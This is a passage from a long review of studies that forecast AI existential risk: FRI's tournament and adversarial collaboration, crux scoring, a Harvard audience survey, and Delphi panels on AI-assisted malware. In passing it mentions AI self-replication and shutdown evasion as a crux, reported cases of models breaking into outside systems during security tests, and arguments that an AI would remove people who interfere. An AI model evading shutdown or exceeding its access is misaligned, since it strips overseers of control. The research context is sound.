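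| Extinction from AI by 2100 | First stage | Last stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Difference | 5.5 points | 2.6 points |
| Ratio | 12 | 7.9 |

The gap shrank by about half in percentage points, but the ratio fell much less. Karger thinks anyone who cares about ratios should conclude there was little convergence. The remaining ratio matters for policy because a measure that is just worth its cost at 0.38% is worth almost eight times its cost at 3%. It also matters for research. According to Rodriguez and Harris, the conclusions of Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used.

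The direction of movement is also odd, because both groups became less worried. The experts therefore moved towards the superforecasters, while the superforecasters moved further from the experts. On a logarithmic scale, which treats equal ratios as equal distances, the experts moved 28% of the initial distance between the groups, and the superforecasters moved away by 11% of that distance. If each group had given its own first forecast and the other group's equal weight on this scale, both would have arrived at 1.7%.

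Discussion may have persuaded some of the experts. But Karger suggests that news about AI safety during those months could also have made them less worried, and in FRI's survey panel, a gap between the two groups narrowed without any debate.

The statistics don't rescue the result. Karger reports a p-value below 0.05, but it assumes that each forecast is independent, and people who have spent weeks reading each other's arguments are not independent. With n people in teams of m, and a correlation of r between teammates' answers, the group contains about as much information as

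n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent people. If r were 0.2, then 80 people in teams of ten would count as about 29. Karger himself doesn't put much weight on the result.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Comments from several participants on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggest that engagement was thin. One remembered spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, then usually waiting more than a week for feedback. By then, this person had forgotten most of the reasoning and had to work from notes. The team felt like a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and most people's notes seemed hastily written. Another participant had often changed their mind in conversation but doubted they had ever done so in a comment thread, and kept wanting to set up calls to find out where people actually disagreed.

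Karger, who read many of the exchanges as they happened, saw excellent ones and others that "felt like two 10-year-olds arguing". He now thinks FRI asked too many questions and gave the debates too little structure. But he saw people update when a teammate pointed out a key fact they had missed. This fits the experiments on other subjects, in which discussion helped when members knew different things.

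Low engagement can't fully explain why so few participants changed their minds, since FRI found that few did even among the most active. Active participants might still have talked past each other, and no one helped them find the point on which they disagreed. FRI tested this in a smaller follow-up in 2023 with much longer and more focused discussions, and again the two sides barely changed their views.

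About a third of the participants left before the end, and experts left at more than twice the rate of superforecasters. As a result, superforecasters went from 53% of the people in the tournament to 65% of those who finished. If people tend to drift towards the view they hear most, the experts were under growing pressure to lower their forecasts.

Drop-out can also change the median even if nobody changes their forecast. Suppose seven experts put the probability of extinction from AI at 1%, 2%, 3%, 6%, 10%, 15% and 20%, for a median of 6%. If the two most worried experts leave, the median falls to 3%, the same halving as in the tournament. If the two least worried leave instead, it rises to 10%. A fair comparison would use only people who forecast at both stages, though it would describe only the kind of people who stay.

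Karger accepts that drop-out was a big problem for measuring changes in belief. He is less worried about its effect on the final medians, because the people who stayed hardly changed their minds and he thinks the people who left wouldn't have changed much either. That is reasonable if those who left had similar views to those who stayed. But it's a little puzzling that the experts' median halved if the experts who stayed hardly changed their minds. A few changed forecasts near the middle of a small group could explain the drop, and so could a change in who was answering.

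The Unjournal, which publishes expert reviews of research papers, raised drop-out among other questions. It published two reviews of the XPT working paper, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). According to *Deep Analysis*, their criticisms included the following:

- whether FRI had considered bias from drop-out adequately;
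- whether its choice of experts was reasonable;
- the lack of training for participants;
- whether seeing "prior forecasts" on the screen anchored people to those numbers;
- confidence intervals that failed to capture the uncertainty properly, and no estimate of how far forecasts depended on each other.

The point about training is good, given how well probability training had worked in the Good Judgment Project. The criticism of the confidence intervals also matters to anyone who quotes the XPT. FRI's intervals measure how much the median might vary with a different sample of similar people, not how uncertain those people are or how wrong they might all be. If everyone in a group answered 1%, the interval would be extremely narrow, even if they all considered the number a wild guess.

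*Deep Analysis* finds no new analysis of drop-out or dependence in the journal version, which contains less about drop-out than the working paper.

**Distrust of the other side's expertise.** People should move towards someone else's forecast only as far as they trust that person's judgement. Karger recalls an exchange in which an expert based a forecast on *The Precipice*, a book in which the philosopher Toby Ord gives his own estimates of existential risks. The superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. The expert took Ord's number to be the result of careful work, but the superforecaster wanted to see that work, and such discussions made no progress.

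Each side had some reason to distrust the other. The superforecasters' records were on short-run questions, and people who choose to study a danger tend to fear it already. Neither point is new information about AI. One participant also wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn, which is plausible because everyone spent the second stage with their own group.

Still, it's difficult to tell distrust from ordinary disagreement using the forecasts alone. A superforecaster who ignores an expert's 6% forecast may think the expert is incompetent, or may respect the expert and have already heard all the arguments. To distinguish the two, FRI would have had to ask participants how much they trusted each other, or test whether the same argument persuaded them more when it came from their own side.

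The superforecasters and experts agreed much more closely on what AI would be able to do than on what effects it would have. The median expert expected an advanced AI system, which FRI defined by a long list of capabilities, in 2046, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2060. The median expert expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the median superforecaster by 2050. But experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

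Different timelines explain only part of the disagreement about extinction. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that superforecasters more than quadrupled their probability of extinction from AI by 2100 when they supposed that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. Their original forecast was 0.38%, so this raised it to more than about 1.5%, which may still be below the 3% that experts gave without that assumption.

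Participants still disagreed about whether developers could make AI systems act on human values, whether people would deploy dangerous systems, and whether governments would step in. Few facts available in 2022 could settle these questions. Karger and his colleagues found little difference between the median short-run forecasts of the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried, so the two groups had few observations with which to persuade each other.

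Participants who gave high probabilities to disasters from AI also tended to give high probabilities to disasters from biology and nuclear weapons. This pattern could reflect a general belief that the world is fragile, which a debate about AI would hardly address. But Karger points out that someone who expects powerful AI might reasonably expect it to make biological and nuclear disasters more likely too.

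**Looking for confirmation.** In their journal paper, Karger and colleagues favour a psychological explanation. They argue that the lack of movement is puzzling if participants weighed evidence as ideal reasoners would, but less so if they looked for evidence that supported their existing views, and did so more freely when they could only be proved wrong far in the future. As support, they report that people strongly concerned about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and also overestimated others' long-run worry about AI.

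Both observations fit the theory, but they also fit a simpler explanation. Someone who sincerely believes that AI will become dangerous after several decades will also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. The overestimates could be explained by the tendency of people with unusual opinions of any kind to think those opinions are more common than they are. The theory should also apply to sceptics, because a forecast about 2100 is no more likely to embarrass them than anyone else. The paper's evidence about AI-risk proponents therefore can't show that they were the ones reasoning badly.

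Karger and colleagues also suspect that their design made it harder for participants to change their minds. People do so more easily in private, when they have not committed themselves in front of others. They concede that giving up the anonymity of the Delphi method "may have been a mistake", and suggest keeping forecasts anonymous through all four stages next time. FRI could test this quite cheaply by assigning some teams to discuss anonymously and others to discuss under their own names.

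Different starting assumptions seem the most important of these explanations. They fit the agreement about asteroids and the near agreement about AI's abilities, while thin engagement and drop-out would have affected every question. Distrust probably made the disagreement worse. The tournament had no comparison groups, so any such ranking is a judgement.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of them were about AI performance on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

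| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated the speed of progress, and superforecasters were further off on all four questions. They had made their last forecasts by the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

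After these results, an observer who had trusted both groups equally should favour the experts on AI, probably by odds much nearer to 3 to 1 than 65 to 1. The higher figure assumes that the four results are independent. In that case, multiplying the four probabilities in each column gives the chance that each group assigned to the whole set, and the experts' product is about 65 times the other group's. But the four results are close to a single piece of evidence, and one typical question would give odds of only about 3 to 1.

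The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology, so it would also be wrong to conclude that experts are better forecasters in general. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high and the experts' was 60 times too high.

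Experts expected faster technological change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made experts more accurate on AI, where change was fast, and less accurate on climate technology, where it was slow. That may be why the two groups were almost equally accurate across the 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Members of the educated public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

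The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. For a forecaster in the middle of the group, that is like moving up to the 84th percentile. The gain is much larger than any difference between superforecasters and experts, so for short-run forecasts, asking several people matters more than which group they come from.

Simple rules also did well. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. The combined median did not beat the trend rule either, and there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule. FRI attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, where simple rules are hard to beat.

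These results shouldn't be applied to forecasts of extinction. A rule that predicts no change will score almost perfectly on catastrophes every year until one occurs. The same rule would have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose much faster than the forecasters expected.

Short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to estimates of risk by 2100, so the scores also couldn't show whose long-run view to trust. Karger had expected this before the questions resolved, because worried and unworried participants had made similar short-run forecasts. Some of the questions that resolve in 2030 may distinguish participants better. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters only slightly.

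In its summary of the scores, FRI does not say whether people's forecasts became more accurate after they talked to their teams, which would be the most useful comparison for judging deliberation. The combined median beat most individuals, but combining forecasts usually helps whether or not the forecasters have talked to each other. Karger said in 2024 that the tournament had not collected enough data to study how short-run forecasts changed between the first and last stages, because it spread participants over 45 short-run questions and many people answered some of them only later. More outcomes will be known in 2030, but they can't make up for the missing first-stage forecasts.

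## Adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023, FRI brought 22 people together for a smaller, more focused debate than its 2022 tournament. The debate was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must show that they can state each other's views fairly and then agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, FRI's March 2024 report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study in detail. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in December 2025 as "Belief updating in AI-risk debates".

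### Two months of argument

FRI recruited eleven "sceptics" (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) from the tournament, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and FRI expected each of them to answer above 10%. FRI began its search for the concerned group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

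The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics did extra reading on the case for AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Everyone argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They used the calls to summarise each other's views and look for questions that might settle part of the dispute. FRI staff moderated about 35 of the calls.

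| Probability of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| People who raised their forecast | 5, plus one who corrected a typing error | 0 |
| People who lowered it | 4 | 6 |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, but the concerned group's median was still 167 times the sceptics', down from 250 times. The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so they didn't clearly move in either direction.

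The debate probably did not cause all of this small change. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to react. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited that reaction. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover, and one gave no reason. Again, FRI had no comparison group that followed the same news without debating.

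Participants learned what their opponents thought. In a final survey, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the answers mostly matched the other side's own. Concerned participants knew that sceptics considered it very hard to kill everyone and distrusted long theoretical arguments. Sceptics knew that their opponents considered alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) an unsolved technical problem. One concerned participant said the sceptics' most helpful point was how long it may take to build AI into the economy. But some people still thought the other side had misunderstood them, and listing an argument requires only a limited understanding of it.

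These results have some precedent. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who had worked with their academic opponents. About 34% said the work had changed their own or their opponent's beliefs, 24% said it had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Some had run studies that showed when each side's theory held. FRI's participants couldn't run an experiment on human extinction, so they looked for events that could happen by 2030 and ought to change people's minds.

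### What a crux is worth

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's forecast on a larger question. FRI and the participants proposed about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions to forecast in ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each. For each question, participants gave the probability of the event and the probability of an AI catastrophe if the event happened. FRI then calculated the probability of catastrophe that their forecasts implied if the event didn't happen.

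Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 3%. She thinks a crux is 15% likely to come true, and would move to 10% if it did. Her forecast today has to be the average of her two possible future forecasts, weighted by how likely each is. If q is her forecast when the crux doesn't come true, then

0.15 × 10% + 0.85 × q = 3%

so q is about 1.8%. She would move up by 7 points or down by about 1.2 points, and her expected shift is

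0.15 × 7 + 0.85 × 1.24 = 2.1 percentage points

Half of this must come from the possible rise and half from the possible fall, because someone who expects to become more worried on average should be more worried already.

The Forecasting Research Institute gives a real example with the same starting numbers. A participant with the alias Eve put the risk of catastrophe at 3%. On a question about cyberattacks, Eve gave a 15% chance that AI would play a part in at least half of the ten costliest attacks before 2030 and a security breach would kill or injure at least 100 people. Eve would have stayed at 3% either way, so for Eve this question had no value as a crux, however bad the attacks might be.

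FRI didn't measure shifts in percentage points, because it considered a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often more important than one from 15% to 18%. It used the expected improvement in a person's logarithmic score. If learning an answer moves someone from p to q, the improvement they expect on the main question is

q × log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

FRI calculated this for both answers to the crux and averaged them, weighting each by its probability. It then divided the average by the most the person could gain, which is the value of learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe. In the example with a 10% forecast, the result is about 8%.

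A sceptic can't expect a crux to change their forecast much. Someone at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%, since a higher chance would mean that today's forecast should already be above 0.1%. Low values for sceptics' cruxes therefore follow partly from their low starting forecasts and don't show that sceptics are closed-minded.

### The strongest cruxes

FRI also measured how much each question would be expected to narrow the disagreement within each of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The last column gives the median pair's result for each question, and the other figures are group medians.

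| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens (concerned / sceptics) | Catastrophe risk if it does (concerned / sceptics) | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 5.4% smaller |
| A robot builds a complex model car from written instructions | 20% / 5% | 25% / 0.2% | 2.8% smaller |
| Two major powers declare a war that lasts at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% | 2.1% smaller |
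| The computing needed for a top result falls a hundredfold within a month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 0.3% | 1.4% smaller |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 0.6% smaller |
| The US adopts at least four of twelve proposed AI policies | 65% / 15% | 20% / 0.1% | 7.1% larger |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | 10.3% larger |

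The question about copying, resources and shutdown was the best one for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting both the ten-minute and the one-hour version. The question with the next highest count was best for only seven pairs.

The middle pair on this question were Blake, a sceptic at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant at 22.9%. Yael's forecast would rise to 30.5% if evaluators found these abilities and fall to 19.4% if they didn't, while Blake's would stay close to 0.2% in both cases. Their disagreement would therefore shrink only if evaluators didn't find the abilities, and would grow if they did.

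Yael gave the event a 31.5% chance, and at that probability the possible rise and fall cancel out. Blake gave it 15%, and FRI combined the two estimates into 22%, which makes the fall more likely than Yael expects. Weighting the two outcomes by this combined estimate reduces the gap between Yael and Blake from 22.7 points to about 21.7. FRI's logarithmic measure gives a similar reduction of 5.35%, which its report converts to 1.2 points.

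The expected convergence therefore depends on a compromise about 2030. If Yael is right about how likely the event is, the crux should not narrow the gap on average, but if Blake is right, it should narrow the gap by more than FRI calculated.

By contrast, the question about alignment researchers would move only the concerned participant in its middle pair, Riley, whose forecast would drop from 30% to 15% if the researchers became less worried and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. The sceptic, Claire, thought the researchers were very unlikely to become less worried and wouldn't have changed forecast in either case. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question said it would make no difference to them.

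For both groups, the most informative question about 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This is sensible if they think such people would do so only in response to good evidence, but it also means that each side largely discounts the other's judgement.

Some popular topics were poor cruxes. The median participant on each side would not have changed their forecast if US economic growth averaged 4% a year until 2030, or if the government required tests of AI systems before release. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* calls the study the best of its kind at exposing how forecasters see the world, but complains that its list of cruxes doesn't help a reader build a model of the world. That complaint is fair for the ten-minute questions, for which FRI collected only brief reasons, but less so for the rest of the report, which quotes both sides at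 length.

The rankings are also shaky. FRI asked about a pair of growing AI disasters twice, first as a ten-minute question and then as a one-hour question. The concerned group's median risk if these disasters happened was 37% the first time and 17% the second, so the same event would have raised their concern by the first answer and lowered it by the second. With eleven people on each side, FRI could not reliably tell most of the cruxes apart.

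### Why the two sides still disagreed

If the groups disagreed mainly about what would happen by 2030, their forecasts should converge when both suppose the same event has happened. They didn't converge on any of the 37 questions. The smallest ratio between the groups' medians was 13, on the one-hour question about AI disasters, where the concerned group's median was 17% and the sceptics' was 1.3%.

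FRI asked about one event at a time, and several surprises together might have a much larger effect. If ten unrelated cruxes each removed 5% of the remaining disagreement, they would remove about 40%. However, few of FRI's questions came near 5%, many would increase the disagreement, and the events are probably related. There may also be better questions that nobody thought of.

The groups differed more about the distant future. Both thought AI would very likely outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100 (median 90% for sceptics and 88% for the concerned). But when FRI asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three sceptics answered "never".

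FRI then asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Chance of at least one of these outcomes from AI | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

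The figures are medians, so they don't add up exactly. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) concludes that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. That is true, but the two groups agree partly because the list of outcomes is longer. For misery caused by human misuse of AI before 2100, the sceptics' median was 4% and the concerned group's was 2%. For deliberate extinction by AI before 2100, the medians were 0.02% and 12%. So the two groups may agree that AI will probably not go badly wrong in the next thousand years, but still expect quite different outcomes if it does.

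Sceptics gave several reasons for expecting a slow transition. A few important tasks may need humans long after AI can do most of the work, as with self-driving cars. Robots may improve more slowly than software, and an AI would need physical abilities to control resources. Society may also choose not to use powerful systems, or find them too expensive. The sceptics gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 without using it widely, compared with 4% from the concerned group.

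The groups also disagreed about what goals an advanced AI would pursue. Concerned participants argued that almost any goal gives an AI reason to acquire resources and remove people who might interfere. Sceptics replied that an AI could have countless goals, few of which require killing everybody, and that violence brings losses and risks to whoever uses it. They wanted to see dangerous behaviour before giving much weight to a theory that predicts it.

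This last dispute is partly about how to reason when there is no close precedent. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Sceptics listed the steps that would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and some concerned participants listed the steps that would all have to go right for it to survive. Which list a forecaster uses can determine the estimate. If five independent steps each have a 50% chance, the chance that all five happen is about 3%. The risk of extinction is then 3% if all five are needed for extinction, but 97% if all five are needed for survival.

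Differences in values seem less important. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI debates from the Lex Fridman Podcast, classifies the premises of arguments as definitional, factual, causal or moral. FRI's participants disagreed mostly about causal premises, such as whether greater intelligence leads to control over the physical world. Their moral views were closer, and one sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

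The evidence therefore suggests that the two groups disagree more because they hold different views of the long run than because they expect different things by 2030. It can't show how much the groups' habits of reasoning contributed to those views, because FRI measured forecasts numerically but studied reasoning mainly through comments. A better test would give both groups theoretical arguments on unrelated subjects where the outcome is known, and check whether the sceptics distrust those arguments too and whether their distrust is justified.

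Misunderstanding and lack of effort now seem less likely to explain the disagreement than they did after the tournament. But FRI picked participants because they disagreed strongly, and people with the firmest views may be the hardest to persuade. A sample of 22 such people can't show how a typical AI researcher or superforecaster would respond to eight weeks of debate.

### What events have settled so far

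One crux was whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture, an open Hilbert problem or an open Millennium Prize problem, all famous questions in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is on the Millennium list. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. In November, mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both the Hilbert and Millennium lists. A panel makes the formal decision under FRI's rules, but the answer looks like a clear "yes".

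The concerned group had given this a 10% chance and the sceptics 20%, so the sceptics forecast it better, even though they were less worried about AI. Neither group considered it an important crux. The concerned group's median risk estimate was 20% if it happened and 23.75% if it didn't, while the sceptics' estimates were 0.12% and 0.10%.

The two groups differed most on whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before release by 2030. The concerned group gave this an 80% chance and the sceptics 10%. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), members of Congress had made three major proposals that included evaluations of advanced AI, but none had become law. The outcome will be some evidence of which group forecasts policy better, though the median participant in each group said it wouldn't affect their view of the risk.

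The strongest crux is harder to settle early. In September 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* described four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Sceptics had asked for this kind of real-world evidence, but it doesn't settle the question, which resolves "yes" only if evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Most of the expected convergence comes from a "no", which can't come before the end of 2030, so the crux is unlikely to bring the groups much closer before then.

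Even after a crux resolves, people may not change their forecasts as they said they would. Concerned participants had mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but three of them lowered their forecasts within weeks because of policy news. The last forecasts in FRI's report date from May 2023, too early to reflect any reaction to the mathematical results. To learn how participants reacted, FRI would need to ask the same 22 people the original question again and compare any changes in their forecasts with the changes they had predicted.

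### A public event at Harvard

People new to the subject seem to change their views more easily. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a book event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk arguing that advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

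About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed surveys before and after. Each chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and 54 stayed in the same range.

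| How much they had heard about the subject before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This fits FRI's result. People learn something when they hear an argument for the first time, but FRI's participants had mostly heard the main arguments before the study ended, and many had heard them before it began. However, Kestin and Soares sorted people by familiarity rather than by how committed they were to their views, so the event doesn't show whether an informed person with no strong opinion would have changed their view.

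Ten people are also too few to support firm conclusions about experts. If each expert had been as likely to move up as the average audience member, there would have been only about a 2% chance that none of the ten did. Using the rate for people who knew "a great deal", the chance would have been about 8%. So the experts were probably harder to persuade than the average listener, but may have been no harder to persuade than other well-informed people. The two experts' moves down could easily be due to chance.

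The event also did not produce agreement. Before it, people gave similar estimates whatever their familiarity with the subject, but afterwards newcomers tended to give higher estimates than experts. People also became more confident, especially the newcomers.

Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience chose to attend, and that some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study. The study had no comparison group, and the survey came straight after the event, so it can't show whether the changes lasted. An audience might move towards the views of whichever speaker it has just heard. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to hear either Soares or an equally capable sceptic, and surveying both groups again several months later.

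## Delphi rounds and other structured elicitation from experts

In a Delphi study, participants give estimates, read what others answered and why, and answer again. This is less demanding than FRI's debates, which brought opponents together to see whether one side could persuade the other. The method was first used in AI forecasting to plan research. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher and colleagues used it to ask experts which questions and methods the field should work on. Researchers have since used it to estimate risks.

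### One round, step by step

The risk-management organisation SaferAI held a two-hour online workshop on how much AI helps criminals write malicious software. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives each expert's estimates from before and after discussion, which few studies of this kind do.

The experts imagined a criminal gang that has already tricked its way into a large company's network, and estimated the chance that it would then create and install working malware. The organisers gave them a starting figure of 25% for a gang without AI, taken from professional forecasters. They described the capability of the gang's AI using Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles, each rated for difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it.

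The experts worked through five puzzles from easiest to hardest, spending 15 minutes on each:

1. For seven and a half minutes, each expert read about the puzzle, supposed that it was the hardest one the AI could solve, and entered a probability and a short reason in a spreadsheet.
2. For five minutes, the experts read each other's entries and discussed them with a moderator, in two separate groups.
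3. In the last two and a half minutes, each expert entered a final estimate, which could be the same as the first.

Afterwards, the organisers averaged the final estimates from both groups.

On the fourth puzzle, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours, the three experts in Group A started at 40%, 55% and 60%. After the discussion, the first moved to 55% and the other two finished at 60%. In Group B, the two experts started at 35% and 32% and both finished at 33%.

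SaferAI used the IDEA protocol, the Delphi variant that allows discussion. The fuller version of the protocol, described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), focuses discussion on the quantities experts disagree about most. Experts also give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range, which is meant to reduce overconfidence.

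### What the discussion changed

The table compares the experts' first and second estimates. The last column shows the difference between the average answers of Groups A and B.

| Fastest human time on the puzzle | Experts | Median | Highest minus lowest | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 7 | 28% → 28% | 50 → 4.5 points | 12 → 1 points |
| 42 minutes | 7 | 35% → 35% | 30 → 18 points | 16 → 14 points |
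| 2 hours 3 minutes | 5 | 30% → 32% | 20 → 15 points | 10 → 9 points |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 5 | 40% → 55% | 28 → 27 points | 18 → 25 points |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 5 | 65% → 70% | 38 → 37 points | 33 → 34 points |

On the easiest puzzle, most of the narrowing came from one expert, whose estimate fell from 75% to 30%. The drop looks more like a corrected misunderstanding than a change of mind, because some experts had interpreted the early questions differently from the rest. The organisers removed two other people's answers for this reason.

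On the two hardest puzzles, the experts within each group moved closer together while the groups moved further apart, much as Navajas and colleagues had found with crowds. Group A had settled on the argument that many gangs have little technical skill and would gain a lot from an AI that could solve such puzzles. Group B had settled on the argument that the puzzles were isolated exercises, whereas real attacks involve many connected problems. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had suggested putting more weight on "is this challenge representative of a real network environment" and less on whether the task was hard.

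The median for the four-hour puzzle rose by 15 points because one person changed their answer. The Group A expert who started at 40% happened to be in the middle of the five. If the organisers had put this expert in Group B, the median might well have fallen to about 33%.

Averaging hides the split between the groups. The experts' final estimates for the hardest puzzle were 70%, 70%, 75%, 38% and 38%. The mean is 58%, about 12 points from the nearest estimate.

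These estimates can't be scored because there is no record of how often gangs with an AI of exactly this ability succeed. The experts' estimates moved closer together within each group, but we can't tell whether they became more accurate. The panel was also small. SaferAI invited 20 people and 11 accepted, but two of these couldn't attend and two left after the first hour. After the organisers removed two sets of answers, only five experts' answers covered every puzzle. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimate each time because the puzzles kept getting harder.

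SaferAI gave experts more time in a later study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). Of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited, nine took part. They gave two rounds of estimates about ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. Superforecasters led a workshop between the rounds. Each expert had up to 50 estimates to make per round, covering the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success at each step and the damage.

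The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a quantity has no upper limit. Some answers also showed signs of haste or fatigue. One expert estimated only a third as many attackers with AI as without it, apparently overlooking the starting value. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

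Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were further from the group's average, as people should if they take disagreement as a reason for doubt. The correlation between distance and width varied widely by expert, from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. These correlations don't measure accuracy, since an outlier with a narrow range may be right.

To pool the answers, the researchers had a computer repeatedly pick one expert at random and draw all the values from that person's estimates. This preserves disagreements that an average would hide. If the experts were split like Groups A and B, the results would form two clusters instead of a single figure in the middle.

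Group B's objection also came up in SaferAI's work. According to the post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, some experts said the puzzle they had to consider wasn't really relevant to the step of the attack they were estimating.

### A panel of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report on a much larger Delphi study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them (79%) completed all three. The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems pursuing their own goals. Experts assessed only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each risk.

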